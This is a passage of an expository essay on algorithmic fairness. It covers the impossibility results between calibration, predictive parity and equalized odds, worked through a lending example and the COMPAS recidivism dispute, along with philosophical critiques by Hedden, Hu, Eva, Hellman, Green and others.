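In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) finds two different ideas behind these results. Equal error rates reflect the idea that people with the same actual outcome should be treated similarly, while predictive parity and calibration reflect the idea that people who are equally likely to repay should be. Both ideas treat like cases alike, but that doesn't settle which is morally right.

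Predictive parity and calibration are different requirements, and they coincide in this example only because the model uses two scores. Suppose half of the approved applicants in A had a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.8, while everyone approved in B had 0.8. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, 85 percent of approved applicants in A would repay and 80 percent in B, which violates predictive parity. Chouldechova also defines calibration more loosely than the formula above, requiring only that a score correspond to the same repayment rate in both groups, not that the rate equal the score. Shah's shrunken scores of 0.53 and 0.47 would meet her definition but not the stricter one.

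Neither version ensures that the lender knows much about its applicants. Kannan (2023), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a forecaster in Phoenix, where it rains on 5 percent of October days. Predicting a 5 percent chance of rain every day would be close to calibrated and nearly useless. A lender could similarly score everyone in A at 0.6 and everyone in B at 0.4. Those scores are calibrated within groups, and with a threshold of 0.5 the lender would approve all of A and none of B.

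Predictive parity also has a loophole. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, report that the most profitable way to equalise precision can include rejecting people who score above an upper threshold. If approved borrowers in group A repaid at too high a rate to satisfy the criterion, the lender could lower precision for that group by rejecting its best applicants.

### Deriving the conflict

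Researchers on educational and employment tests knew by the 1970s that different definitions of fairness could be incompatible. Chouldechova's version of the result uses only the counts of right and wrong decisions.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN would repay, and the lender approves a share TPR (the true positive rate) of them, so it makes TPR × pN good loans. For every good loan it also makes (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones, since PPV is the share of its loans that are good. Dividing the number of bad loans by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

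FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

In group A the base rate is 0.6, so the formula gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.889 = 0.333. In group B the base rate is 0.4, so it gives 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.111. Both results match the counts.

The formula holds however the lender reaches its decisions. If precision is the same in both groups, the middle term is too, so only the base rate can make the ratio of FPR to TPR differ. With base rates of 60 and 40 percent, that ratio must be 2.25 times as high in group A as in the other group. The lender therefore cannot equalise precision and both error rates unless it makes no bad loans, or no loans at all.

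It can still choose which criterion to give up. It could equalise the true positive rates at a precision of 80 percent by approving only 150 of the 200 people in A who score 0.8. Creditworthy people in each group would have a 66.7 percent chance of approval, but the false positive rate would be 25 percent in A and 11.1 percent in the other group. To equalise the false positive rates instead, it would have to approve only about 67 of those 200, which would lower the true positive rate in A to 30 percent.

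The lender could instead give up equal precision. Suppose it approved a random 164 of the 200 people in A who score 0.8, and in B all 100 who score 0.8 plus a random 36 of the 200 who score 0.2. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of about 73 percent and a false positive rate of about 27 percent, which satisfies equalized odds. But only 64 percent of the borrowers in B would repay, well below the break-even point of 75 percent, and the lender would lose about 27G overall. With these scores and costs, the lender can satisfy equalized odds without losing money only by refusing all 600 applicants.

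Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. The share of a group that the lender approves is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are each the same in A and B, as equalized odds requires, the approval rates differ by (0.6 − 0.4) × (TPR − FPR). They can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, a condition that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines. The lender would then approve future defaulters at the same rate as people who would repay, which is no better than choosing applicants at random.

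Demographic parity and predictive parity are easier to combine. If the lender approves 100 people with a score of 0.8 in each group, it approves a third of each group, and 80 percent of borrowers repay in both. The conflict reappears among the people it refuses, because half of those in A would have repaid but only a fifth of those in B. Checking precision alone would not detect this difference.

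### The same conflict in scores

A lender might hope to avoid the problem by publishing only scores and leaving the decisions to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class, meaning that people who would repay have the same average score in each group.
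- Balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who would default.

The balance conditions adapt equal error rates to scores. The lender fails both. People who would repay have an average score of 0.73 in A and 0.60 in B, and people who would default have an average of 0.40 in A and 0.27 in B.

The proof takes a few lines. If scores are calibrated, then the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would repay, which is 180 in A and 120 in B. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x that of people who would default. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so

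180y + 120x = 180 and 120y + 180x = 120.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who would repay must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

The other exception is equal base rates. If 150 people in each group would repay, the two equations become identical and no longer force x and y to take particular values. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would then satisfy all three conditions, though the scores would not help the lender predict who will repay. Equal base rates do not guarantee that a model meets the conditions, since a poorly built model can still make more mistakes in one group.

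Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that when scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores. They point out that their theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, so a loan officer or judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict.

### The dispute over COMPAS

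These theorems came out of an argument about COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use for defendants. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software was biased against Black people. Its story included pairs of defendants, such as a woman and a man who were both arrested for petty theft. The woman, who had four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 out of 10 and committed no further offence. The man, who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, scored 3 and went on to commit grand theft. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the case against COMPAS depends on the totals across all defendants.

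For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. Its reporters matched names and birth dates to court records to see who was charged with a new crime. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk". The results for defendants with two years of records were as follows.

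| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

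"Positive" here means reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled positive nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have been labelled low risk.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered with a 37-page critique, *Response to ProPublica*, which "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe mainly argued that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates and measured the wrong thing. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both races. Other researchers who defended COMPAS found that its scores were well calibrated by race.

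Northpointe had objected to combining the medium and high categories. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* showed that when only high scores counted as risky, the ratio of false positive rates rose from about two to three. ProPublica also said it had accounted for base rates. In a regression that adjusted for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

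These regressions show that a few facts about the defendants don't account for the whole gap, but not that COMPAS used race, which isn't one of its inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire covers more factors than the regressions controlled for. Chouldechova's formula also applies to defendants with similar records, so if base rates differ between groups of these defendants, equal precision still produces unequal error rates.

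ProPublica's other statistical reply was mistaken. It calculated likelihood ratios, which are the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and got 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. It concluded that White defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. But in its own table, 59 percent of the White defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a label changes a group's starting odds of reoffending, and those odds were higher for Black defendants. When precision is equal but base rates differ, the likelihood ratios must also differ, so this was another form of the same conflict.

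The theorems showed that both sides had reported real properties of COMPAS. Applied to ProPublica's other figures, the formula gives exactly the false positive rates ProPublica reported. Because the higher-risk label had roughly the same precision for both races, but 51 percent of one group reoffended and 39 percent of the other, the error rates could not all be equal. The gaps ProPublica found are therefore weak evidence that Northpointe was careless or hostile, because a carefully built tool of similar accuracy would have shown gaps too.

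These gaps can harm defendants when a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty, even if the label is equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova calculated that if everyone with a higher-risk label spent a year in jail and nobody else did, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 months, compared with 2.8 months for White defendants who would not have reoffended.

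The theorems also did not show that the gaps had to be this large. The gaps grow with the difference in base rates and shrink as precision improves, and COMPAS was not very precise. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 64 percent of the time. In the lending example, if a better model had a precision of 95 percent and a true positive rate of 90 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would be 7 percent in A and 3 percent in B. The criteria would still conflict, but the gap in false positive rates would be four percentage points instead of 22.

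The figures are not fully reliable. ProPublica checked 400 of its matched records and found errors in 3.75 percent. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a more important mistake in how ProPublica assembled the two-year data that hundreds of later analyses rely on. Records of arrests and charges also miss unsolved crimes, so the base rates may differ from the true rates of reoffending.

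### How much room the result leaves

The theorems rule out exact equality, which no real system achieves anyway. A regulator would more likely set a tolerance, so in practice it matters how much a small tolerance allows.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) found large sets of models that come close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible criteria at once, and it concludes that developers can often do this without losing accuracy. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reviews this line of work, including tests on 18 real datasets, and agrees that the trade-offs developers face are often smaller than the theorems imply. Chouldechova had already noticed that letting precision differ slightly between Black and White defendants allows a wide range of error rates.

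How small the difference can be depends on the case. In ProPublica's data, giving Black defendants exactly the same error rates as White defendants would have required the higher-risk label to have a precision of 70 percent for Black defendants, compared with 59 percent for White defendants. This 11-point gap may be tolerable, but it means that the same label indicates noticeably different risks for the two groups. Keeping precision equal and matching only the false positive rates would be worse, since Chouldechova estimated that it would require labelling about 70 percent of Black reoffenders low risk, instead of 28 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal.

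Suppose a regulator tells the lender to keep the gaps between A and B in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision within 10 percentage points. The lender can comply by approving 180 of the 200 people in A who score 0.8, along with all 100 people in B who score 0.8 and 20 who score 0.2. The true positive rate is then 80 percent in A and 70 percent in B, the false positive rate is 30 and 20 percent, and the precision is 80 and 70 percent. The lender's profit falls from 60G to 12G.

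But a profit-seeking lender would instead approve only 126 of the 200 people in A and 99 of the 100 in B, which also complies. Precision stays at 80 percent, both error gaps are 10 points, and the profit is 45G. The lender has refused 75 more people who score 0.8, 60 of whom would have repaid, and has helped nobody. So a tolerance does allow compromises between the criteria, as the optimistic studies found, but some of them are bad.

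Recent work maps these options as a Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot do better on one criterion without doing worse on another. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied approximate versions of the two ideas that Green describes. When each person's group can be determined from the data, the frontier between them is convex, so the first small departure from equal meaning improves error rates the most, and each further departure improves them less. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that developers have some choice even if they refuse any departure, because rules that fully satisfy equal meaning can differ in how unequal their error rates are. It also gives a way to find the least unequal rule.

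Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculated a minimum price for useful predictions. Add the gap in approval rates to the larger of the two gaps in error rates. For decisions like the lender's, the sum must be at least

|p_A − p_B| × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR − FPR, in either group, measures how well the decisions distinguish people who would repay from people who would default. For the original lender this difference is 56 percentage points, so the combined gap must be at least 11 points. It is actually 56. For the lender that satisfies equalized odds, the difference is 45 points and the combined gap is 9, exactly the minimum. By this measure, the lender could remove most of the inequality by giving up about a fifth of its ability to tell good borrowers from bad. It would also go from a profit to a loss, because the measure gives no extra weight to defaults and the lender's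 accounts do.

On COMPAS and two income datasets, Smola and Smola found that several standard methods for removing group information kept much less predictive information than this limit allows. Much of the trade-off in those cases was therefore due to the methods rather than the limit itself.

The paper's title refers to a different result. If the two groups' data differ at all, no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair, because some further comparison will still find a difference. This result is true, but it relies on a very broad idea of unfairness, in which even a difference in the average length of credit histories would count. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference became too small to measure after only two well-chosen criteria.

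The conflict depends on unequal base rates, so some researchers would rather change the base rates. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) adjusts the data to resemble an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no effect and the group criteria are compatible. However, the lender's borrowers would still have to repay their loans in the real world. Green proposes reducing both the social inequalities that make base rates differ and the harm that an unfavourable decision does. If a refused applicant could get a smaller loan on decent terms, the criteria would conflict as much as before, but the lender's choice between them would matter less.

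### Groups within groups

Every applicant belongs to many groups, not just A or B. Suppose that A and B each contain 150 men and 150 women, and that the lender approves every woman in A, every man in B and nobody else. It approves half of A, half of B, half of the men and half of the women. It therefore satisfies demographic parity whether applicants are grouped by race or by sex, even though it rejects every man in A and every woman in B. If half the people in each of the four subgroups would repay, the lender also satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity under either grouping.

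This problem arose in practice with COMPAS. The defence of the score concerned race, but ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. A judge who took the rating at face value would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Chouldechova mentions a similar pattern in a risk score that federal probation officers use, which early studies found to be calibrated by race but not by sex.

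One remedy is to check the subgroups as well, but Michael Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that checking only a few can miss unfairness in others. The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than the lender has applicants. Approval rates in small subgroups are also unreliable. If a lender approves people at random half the time, its approval rate in a subgroup of ten will typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points by chance.

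The philosopher Lily Hu goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and argues that a score can be calibrated for every group to which people belong only if it predicts perfectly. Suppose that of the 200 people in A who score 0.8, 100 are nurses, 90 percent of whom would repay, and 100 are shop workers, 70 percent of whom would. The score is calibrated for A but too low for the nurses and too high for the shop workers. Hu concludes that calibration lacks its supposed advantage, that a score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to.

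Correcting the scores would leave the shop workers worse off than when the lender could not tell them apart from the nurses. With accurate scores of 0.9 for the nurses and 0.7 for the shop workers, and a threshold of 0.75, the lender would refuse all 100 shop workers, 70 of whom would have repaid.

Multicalibration is a set of methods for calibrating a score across many overlapping groups at once. Benger and Ligett note that full calibration across groups may be impossible when the data do not completely reveal who belongs to which group. If people with a certain file repay 90 percent of the time in group A and 70 percent in group B, a lender that sees only the file must give them all the same score, which will be wrong for at least one group.

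## Which group measure, if any, expresses fairness

The conflict between group criteria matters most if a fair system has to meet all of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that it has to meet one at most. A single fair system that violates a criterion proves that fairness does not require that criterion. People disagree about whether any real scoring system is fair, so Hedden invented one that uses coins.

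### Coins in two rooms

In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

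| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Got heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Accuracy | 16 of 20 = 80% | 12 of 20 = 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected, it meets only calibration within groups. Unequal base rates usually explain such violations, but the base rates here are equal. The error rates differ because room B has more close calls. Yet nobody in room B has grounds for complaint, because the algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. Hedden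 concludes that fairness requires none of the ten criteria it violates.

Hedden argues separately for calibration. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance in one group and a 60 percent chance in another, users would have to interpret it differently depending on the person's group. He thinks this probably makes calibration necessary for fairness, but not sufficient, since a fair algorithm may also have to ignore race and its proxies. These two requirements can conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30 percent chance. An algorithm can be calibrated within each room only if it takes the room into account. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration.

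### Whether rooms can stand for races

Hedden's critics object that race is very different from a randomly assigned room. In a reply summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), Hertweck and three colleagues distinguish predictions based on data about one person from predictions based on data about similar people. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a credit score mostly reflects how other people with similar files behaved. A refused applicant can object to being judged by those people's defaults, an objection that someone with a coin marked 0.4 doesn't have.

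History also affects what people can show about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Gray Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan find it hard to prove it. He calls this problem evidentiary unfairness. The lender's figures fit this description, since a larger share of the good borrowers in B than in A have the low score. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) similarly argue in *Proceed with Caution* that formal tests cannot fully identify which cases are truly similar, because they leave out existing injustice.

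Hedden acknowledges these differences but replies that one counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute a criterion. This is correct if the criterion is supposed to hold for every conceivable pair of groups. But a critic could make the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates between groups with a history of injustice, and the coin example wouldn't refute that.

Chance also explains much less in real data than in Hedden's example, where it produces the whole gap between the two rooms. If the non-reoffending defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data had been split into two rooms by lottery, the rooms' false positive rates would typically have differed by one or two percentage points. The actual gap between Black and White defendants was 21 points. A gap that size needs an explanation other than chance, and differences in base rates account for some of it. Hedden accepts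 that violating one of the criteria he rejects can be evidence of unfairness.

### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Calibration is the one criterion that the coin example didn't rule out, but Lily Hu argues that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) illustrates the problem this creates for someone interpreting a score. Emily, a White woman aged 20, has a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80 percent chance of some outcome. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80 percent of White people, 80 percent of 20-year-olds, 67.5 percent of women and 70 percent of White women aged 20. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but a judge can't tell from that which of these figures to apply to Emily.

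Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu thinks supporters of calibration have assumed a solution without arguing for one. If they had a general method for finding the right class for each person, they could determine Emily's chance directly and would not need calibration to interpret her score. The problem can't arise with Hedden's coins, because each label gives the person's true chance.

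Supporters could instead claim only that a judge who knows just Emily's score and race has no reason to interpret the score differently because of her race. This is true and has some value, but in Hu's numbers it stops being true once the judge also learns her sex. Among women with a score of 8, the outcome occurs for 70 percent of Black women and 65 percent of White women. Hu also considers the even weaker claim that scores mean the same for groups on average, and calls it "cold comfort" to the individuals whom the algorithm scores.

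In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives a different reason to doubt that fairness requires calibration. He argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. But interviewers seldom write down probabilities, so a lack of calibration is usually invisible. If a company discovered that women whom its interviewers had rated "promising" did much better in the job than men with the same rating, many people would suspect the interviewers of underrating women.

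### Tracking base rates

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker criterion, base rate tracking. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defines it as a requirement that

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B.

The lender passes because both differences are 0.2, and the coin algorithm passes because both are zero. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that every score calibrated within groups tracks base rates, so Hedden's example cannot count against Eva's criterion. But a score can track base rates without being calibrated within groups. A lender that gave everyone in A a score of 0.7 and everyone in B 0.5 would pass, although both scores are 0.1 too high.

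Eva illustrates the difference between the criteria with an insurer that scores drivers by their credit record. A good record gets a risk score of 5 percent and a bad one 10 percent. Among old drivers, the true risks are 2.5 and 5 percent, while young drivers have a risk of 3.75 percent whatever their record. The scores are not calibrated by age, but if the four kinds of driver are equally common, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk. Eva considers the insurer fair to both age groups. Hu disagrees, because the insurer separates young drivers by credit record even though the record doesn't predict their risk. Hu also thinks an old driver with a good record, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver, will not be much consoled that old drivers with bad records benefit from getting the same score as safer young drivers.

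Averages can hide worse mistakes than these. The lender could shuffle its scores at random within each group, so that they had nothing to do with who would repay, and still pass.

Moving from calibration to this weaker criterion also doesn't remove the conflict with equal error rates. Let x be the average score of people who would default, and let m be the average amount by which the scores of people who would repay fall short of 1. In a group with base rate p,

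average score − base rate = x − p(x + m).

The balance conditions require x and m to be the same in both groups. The right-hand side can then be equal in A and B only if p is also the same or if the predictions are perfect (x + m = 0). Stewart and colleagues found the same result for a version of base rate tracking that uses ratios instead of differences.

Eva's criterion requires that groups' average scores differ no more than their base rates do, and no less. The second requirement seems reasonable when courts assess men and women. If women reoffend much less often, giving them the same average risk score as men treats them as more dangerous than they are. But the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness objects that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports scan everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something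 forbidden, and many people would find it less fair to search only those who seem riskiest.

Eva's criterion concerns scores, not the decisions made with them, so this objection does not apply to it, though it is a good objection to basing every decision on risk. An airport could estimate accurately how likely each passenger is to carry a weapon and still scan every bag, because scanning barely inconveniences passengers and a missed weapon could kill many people. A lender could score its applicants accurately and charge them all the same interest rate.

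### Errors and what they cost

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration is the wrong measure of fairness because it concerns what a decision-maker ought to believe about someone, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She recommends comparing each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS produced about 151 false positives for every 100 false negatives among Black defendants, and about 76 per 100 among White defendants. A court that cared less about jailing harmless Black people than harmless White people could produce figures like these.

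But an impartial court could produce unequal ratios too, so Hellman thinks they are a reason to suspect unfairness but do not constitute it. The lender example shows why this caution is right. The lender applies the same threshold to everyone and gives a default the same weight in both groups, but because the base rates differ, it makes two bad loans for every good borrower it refuses in A and one bad loan for every two good borrowers it refuses in B. Even equal base rates would not guarantee equal ratios, since the coin algorithm makes three false positives for each false negative in room A and one for each in room B.

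Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, explain why these ratios matter. They argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group compared with people in another, not on the outcomes each group gets. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people resent those who fail to show them goodwill. A lender that required a score of 0.75 in A and 0.9 in B would be acting as if a default were three times as bad as a repaid loan is good in A, but nine times as bad in B. Good borrowers in B could reasonably resent that. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in error ratios as initial evidence of unequal concern. The thresholds are better evidence when an auditor can see them, because they do not depend on how many close calls each group has.

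A lender might also harm group B without any ill will, by buying a bad model and never checking it. Failing to check could itself show a lack of concern. But a lender that checked carefully and found no better model would seem blameless, even if good borrowers in B kept losing out.

Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but thinks the costs of errors matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he argues that a decision-maker should weigh these costs equally across groups, and should use different thresholds if an error costs one group more. The earlier threshold that counted the borrower's interests was 0.5, assuming a loan was worth 3G to someone who repaid it. Suppose a loan is worth 5G to such a borrower in B, where people have smaller savings and fewer other lenders. The threshold for B then falls to 0.4, and an applicant with a score of 0.45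 gets a loan in B but not in A. This is fair on average, but it gives a rich applicant in B an advantage over a poor one in A. The lender could avoid this by asking applicants about their savings.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. Their reasons depend on actual history and need not hold in every imaginable world. So Hedden's coins are not a counterexample to their view, because room B has no history of disadvantage and nobody could improve the predictions. The lender in the running example currently passes, because it is right about 80 percent of people in each group. It would fail if it predicted less accurately for group B because it ignored rent payments, which many people in B make instead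 of loan repayments.

The harm an error does also depends on how the decision-maker uses the prediction. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a higher-risk label from COMPAS. If courts jail people with that label, these errors do serious harm, and Black defendants bear more of it. If a county instead used the label to offer free drug treatment and help with rent, the people wrongly labeled higher-risk would receive help, while reoffenders rated low risk would get none. COMPAS gave a low-risk rating to a much larger share of White reoffenders than Black reoffenders, so White defendants would have the stronger complaint, even though the predictions are the same.

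In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson recommends that courts and police respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever they can. This would help only if the support benefited the people who received it. A treatment programme that sent people to jail for missing appointments would impose much of the same burden as restraint.

### Equal claims and equal chances

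Sune Holm tries to choose between the measures using Broome's idea that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of receiving it. In Holm's main example, doctors use an algorithm to decide which patients should see a specialist about diabetic eye disease. Holm reasons that if everyone with the disease has an equal claim to a referral, their chances of getting one should not depend on race or sex. He concludes that Broome's theory favours equal error rates over predictive parity.

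Castro objects that a group's error rate is not the chance of error that each member faces. The lender approves two thirds of the good borrowers in group B, but none of them has a two-thirds chance of a loan, because those who score 0.8 are certain to get one and those who score 0.2 are certain to be refused. Equalizing error rates between the groups would not change this. Holm's approach also has trouble with claims of different strengths, because it only covers how to treat people whose claims are equal.

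Castro explains fairness with counterfactuals instead of chances. Suppose a hospital draws lots for a kidney and the winner has friends on the staff. Even if the laws of physics had already determined the result, the draw was fair as long as the losers would still have lost had they been the ones with friends there. A prediction can be fair in the same way if the person's race did not influence it, assuming race is irrelevant to her claim.

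To handle claims of different strengths, Castro considers how easily a mistaken decision could have been correct. Two admissions systems for a law school might be equally accurate overall, though one uses each applicant's two best results from three attempts at the entrance exam and the other uses the education of the applicant's parents. If luck causes the errors in exam results, a qualified applicant whom the first system rejects could easily have got in on another day. The second system would almost certainly reject her again, because her parents' education would be the same. Comparing the systems' error rates would not reveal this difference.

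On Castro's account, group error rates are evidence about what caused the individual decisions, which is close to Hellman's view. The account therefore faces the same objection as counterfactual fairness, that there may be no fact about what someone's file would have contained if she had been of another race.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, require equal statistical prospects for people who are equal in whatever features justify unequal outcomes. A lender applying this principle would have to decide what those features are. If only actual repayment justifies getting a loan, the principle supports equal error rates. If a person's estimated chance of repaying is enough, the original lender already complies, because it treats everyone with the same score alike.

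### Judging more than the decision

Green thinks that choosing between these measures is the wrong task. He compares the search for a fair measure to formal equality, the idea that a contest is fair if the judges apply one standard to everyone's qualifications at the time. A university that admits students strictly by their grades satisfies formal equality even if Black applicants went to much worse schools. Under substantive equality, fairness also depends on why people's qualifications differ and what happens to those who lose.

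Green's best argument is that even a model that made no mistakes would punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. Such a model would meet calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds all at once. But if courts in Broward County had used it to jail everyone who was going to reoffend, they would have jailed 51 percent of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data and 39 percent of the White defendants. Green attributes the higher rate of crime among Black Americans to past and present discrimination. None of these three measures would reveal the difference in jailing rates. Demographic parity would, but it would not show whether the remedy should be better schools, fewer people in jail or different labels.

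He concludes that the conflict is a serious dilemma only when an oppressed group has more of the characteristics that count against people and the decision harms those who have them. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe two similar problems with formally fair contests. Before the contest, privileged people can turn their advantages into qualifications. Afterwards, the losers fall further behind, as when a borrower with bad credit gets a loan at such high interest that she defaults and her credit gets worse.

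Green's proposal to reduce the harm of unfavourable decisions works best where officials can change the consequences of a score, for example by replacing jail with a weekly phone call. It helps less when a lender has 150 loans for 300 applicants, because some applicants must go without.

Hedden defends calibration, but he accepts some of this. He compares a scoring algorithm to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. He thinks it would be better for a government to cut poor drivers' income tax than to exempt them from the charge. Similarly, it may be better to leave a fair algorithm alone and pay reparations, reform criminal justice or set different thresholds. Green is more worried that the algorithm will hinder such reforms. Once a court has a risk score that passes a fairness test, jailing people for what they might do can look like a reasonable policy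 that only needed better predictions.

Under either approach, the lender's developers can do little about schools or wages in group B. Hedden acknowledges that people who design algorithms often lack the power to make such changes, and thinks that they should then sometimes modify or abandon even a fair algorithm if its effects are bad enough. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, recommends studying how automated decisions affect people's welfare, because most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests. The running example supports this criticism, since the lender would choose calibrated scores and a single threshold of 0.75 to maximise its profit.

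Developers can still calculate how much a less harmful form of refusal would cost. Suppose the lender offered each of the 300 people who score 0.2 a starter loan one twentieth of the usual size, and the same people repaid and defaulted as before. The lender would lose 33G on these loans, reducing its total profit from 60G to 27G. Sixty people, 40 of them in B, would gain a record of repayment that the original policy denied them. The other 240 would default on a small debt, so whether the offer did more good than harm would depend partly on whether the lender reported those defaults to other lenders.

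## What the data and the predicted outcome stand for

When one lender reports a default, it appears in every other lender's data as a fact about the borrower. Fairness tests also rely on these records, because an auditor needs to know who repaid to calculate a true positive rate or check calibration, and usually has only the recorded outcome. If the records are less accurate for one group than another, a model can learn the error and still pass the test, because the auditor checks its predictions against the same records.

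Suppose that "repaying" in the running example means never falling 90 days behind. Of the 200 people in B who score 0.2, 40 would repay by this definition. Suppose another 60 would fall behind after losing a job but later pay in full, while nobody in A would do the same. Half of the 200 would then pay back everything they borrowed, compared with a fifth of the people in A with the same score. The scores would still pass a test of calibration within groups, because the auditor would count the 60 late payers as failures, just as the lender does.

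### Predicting cost in place of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target variable.

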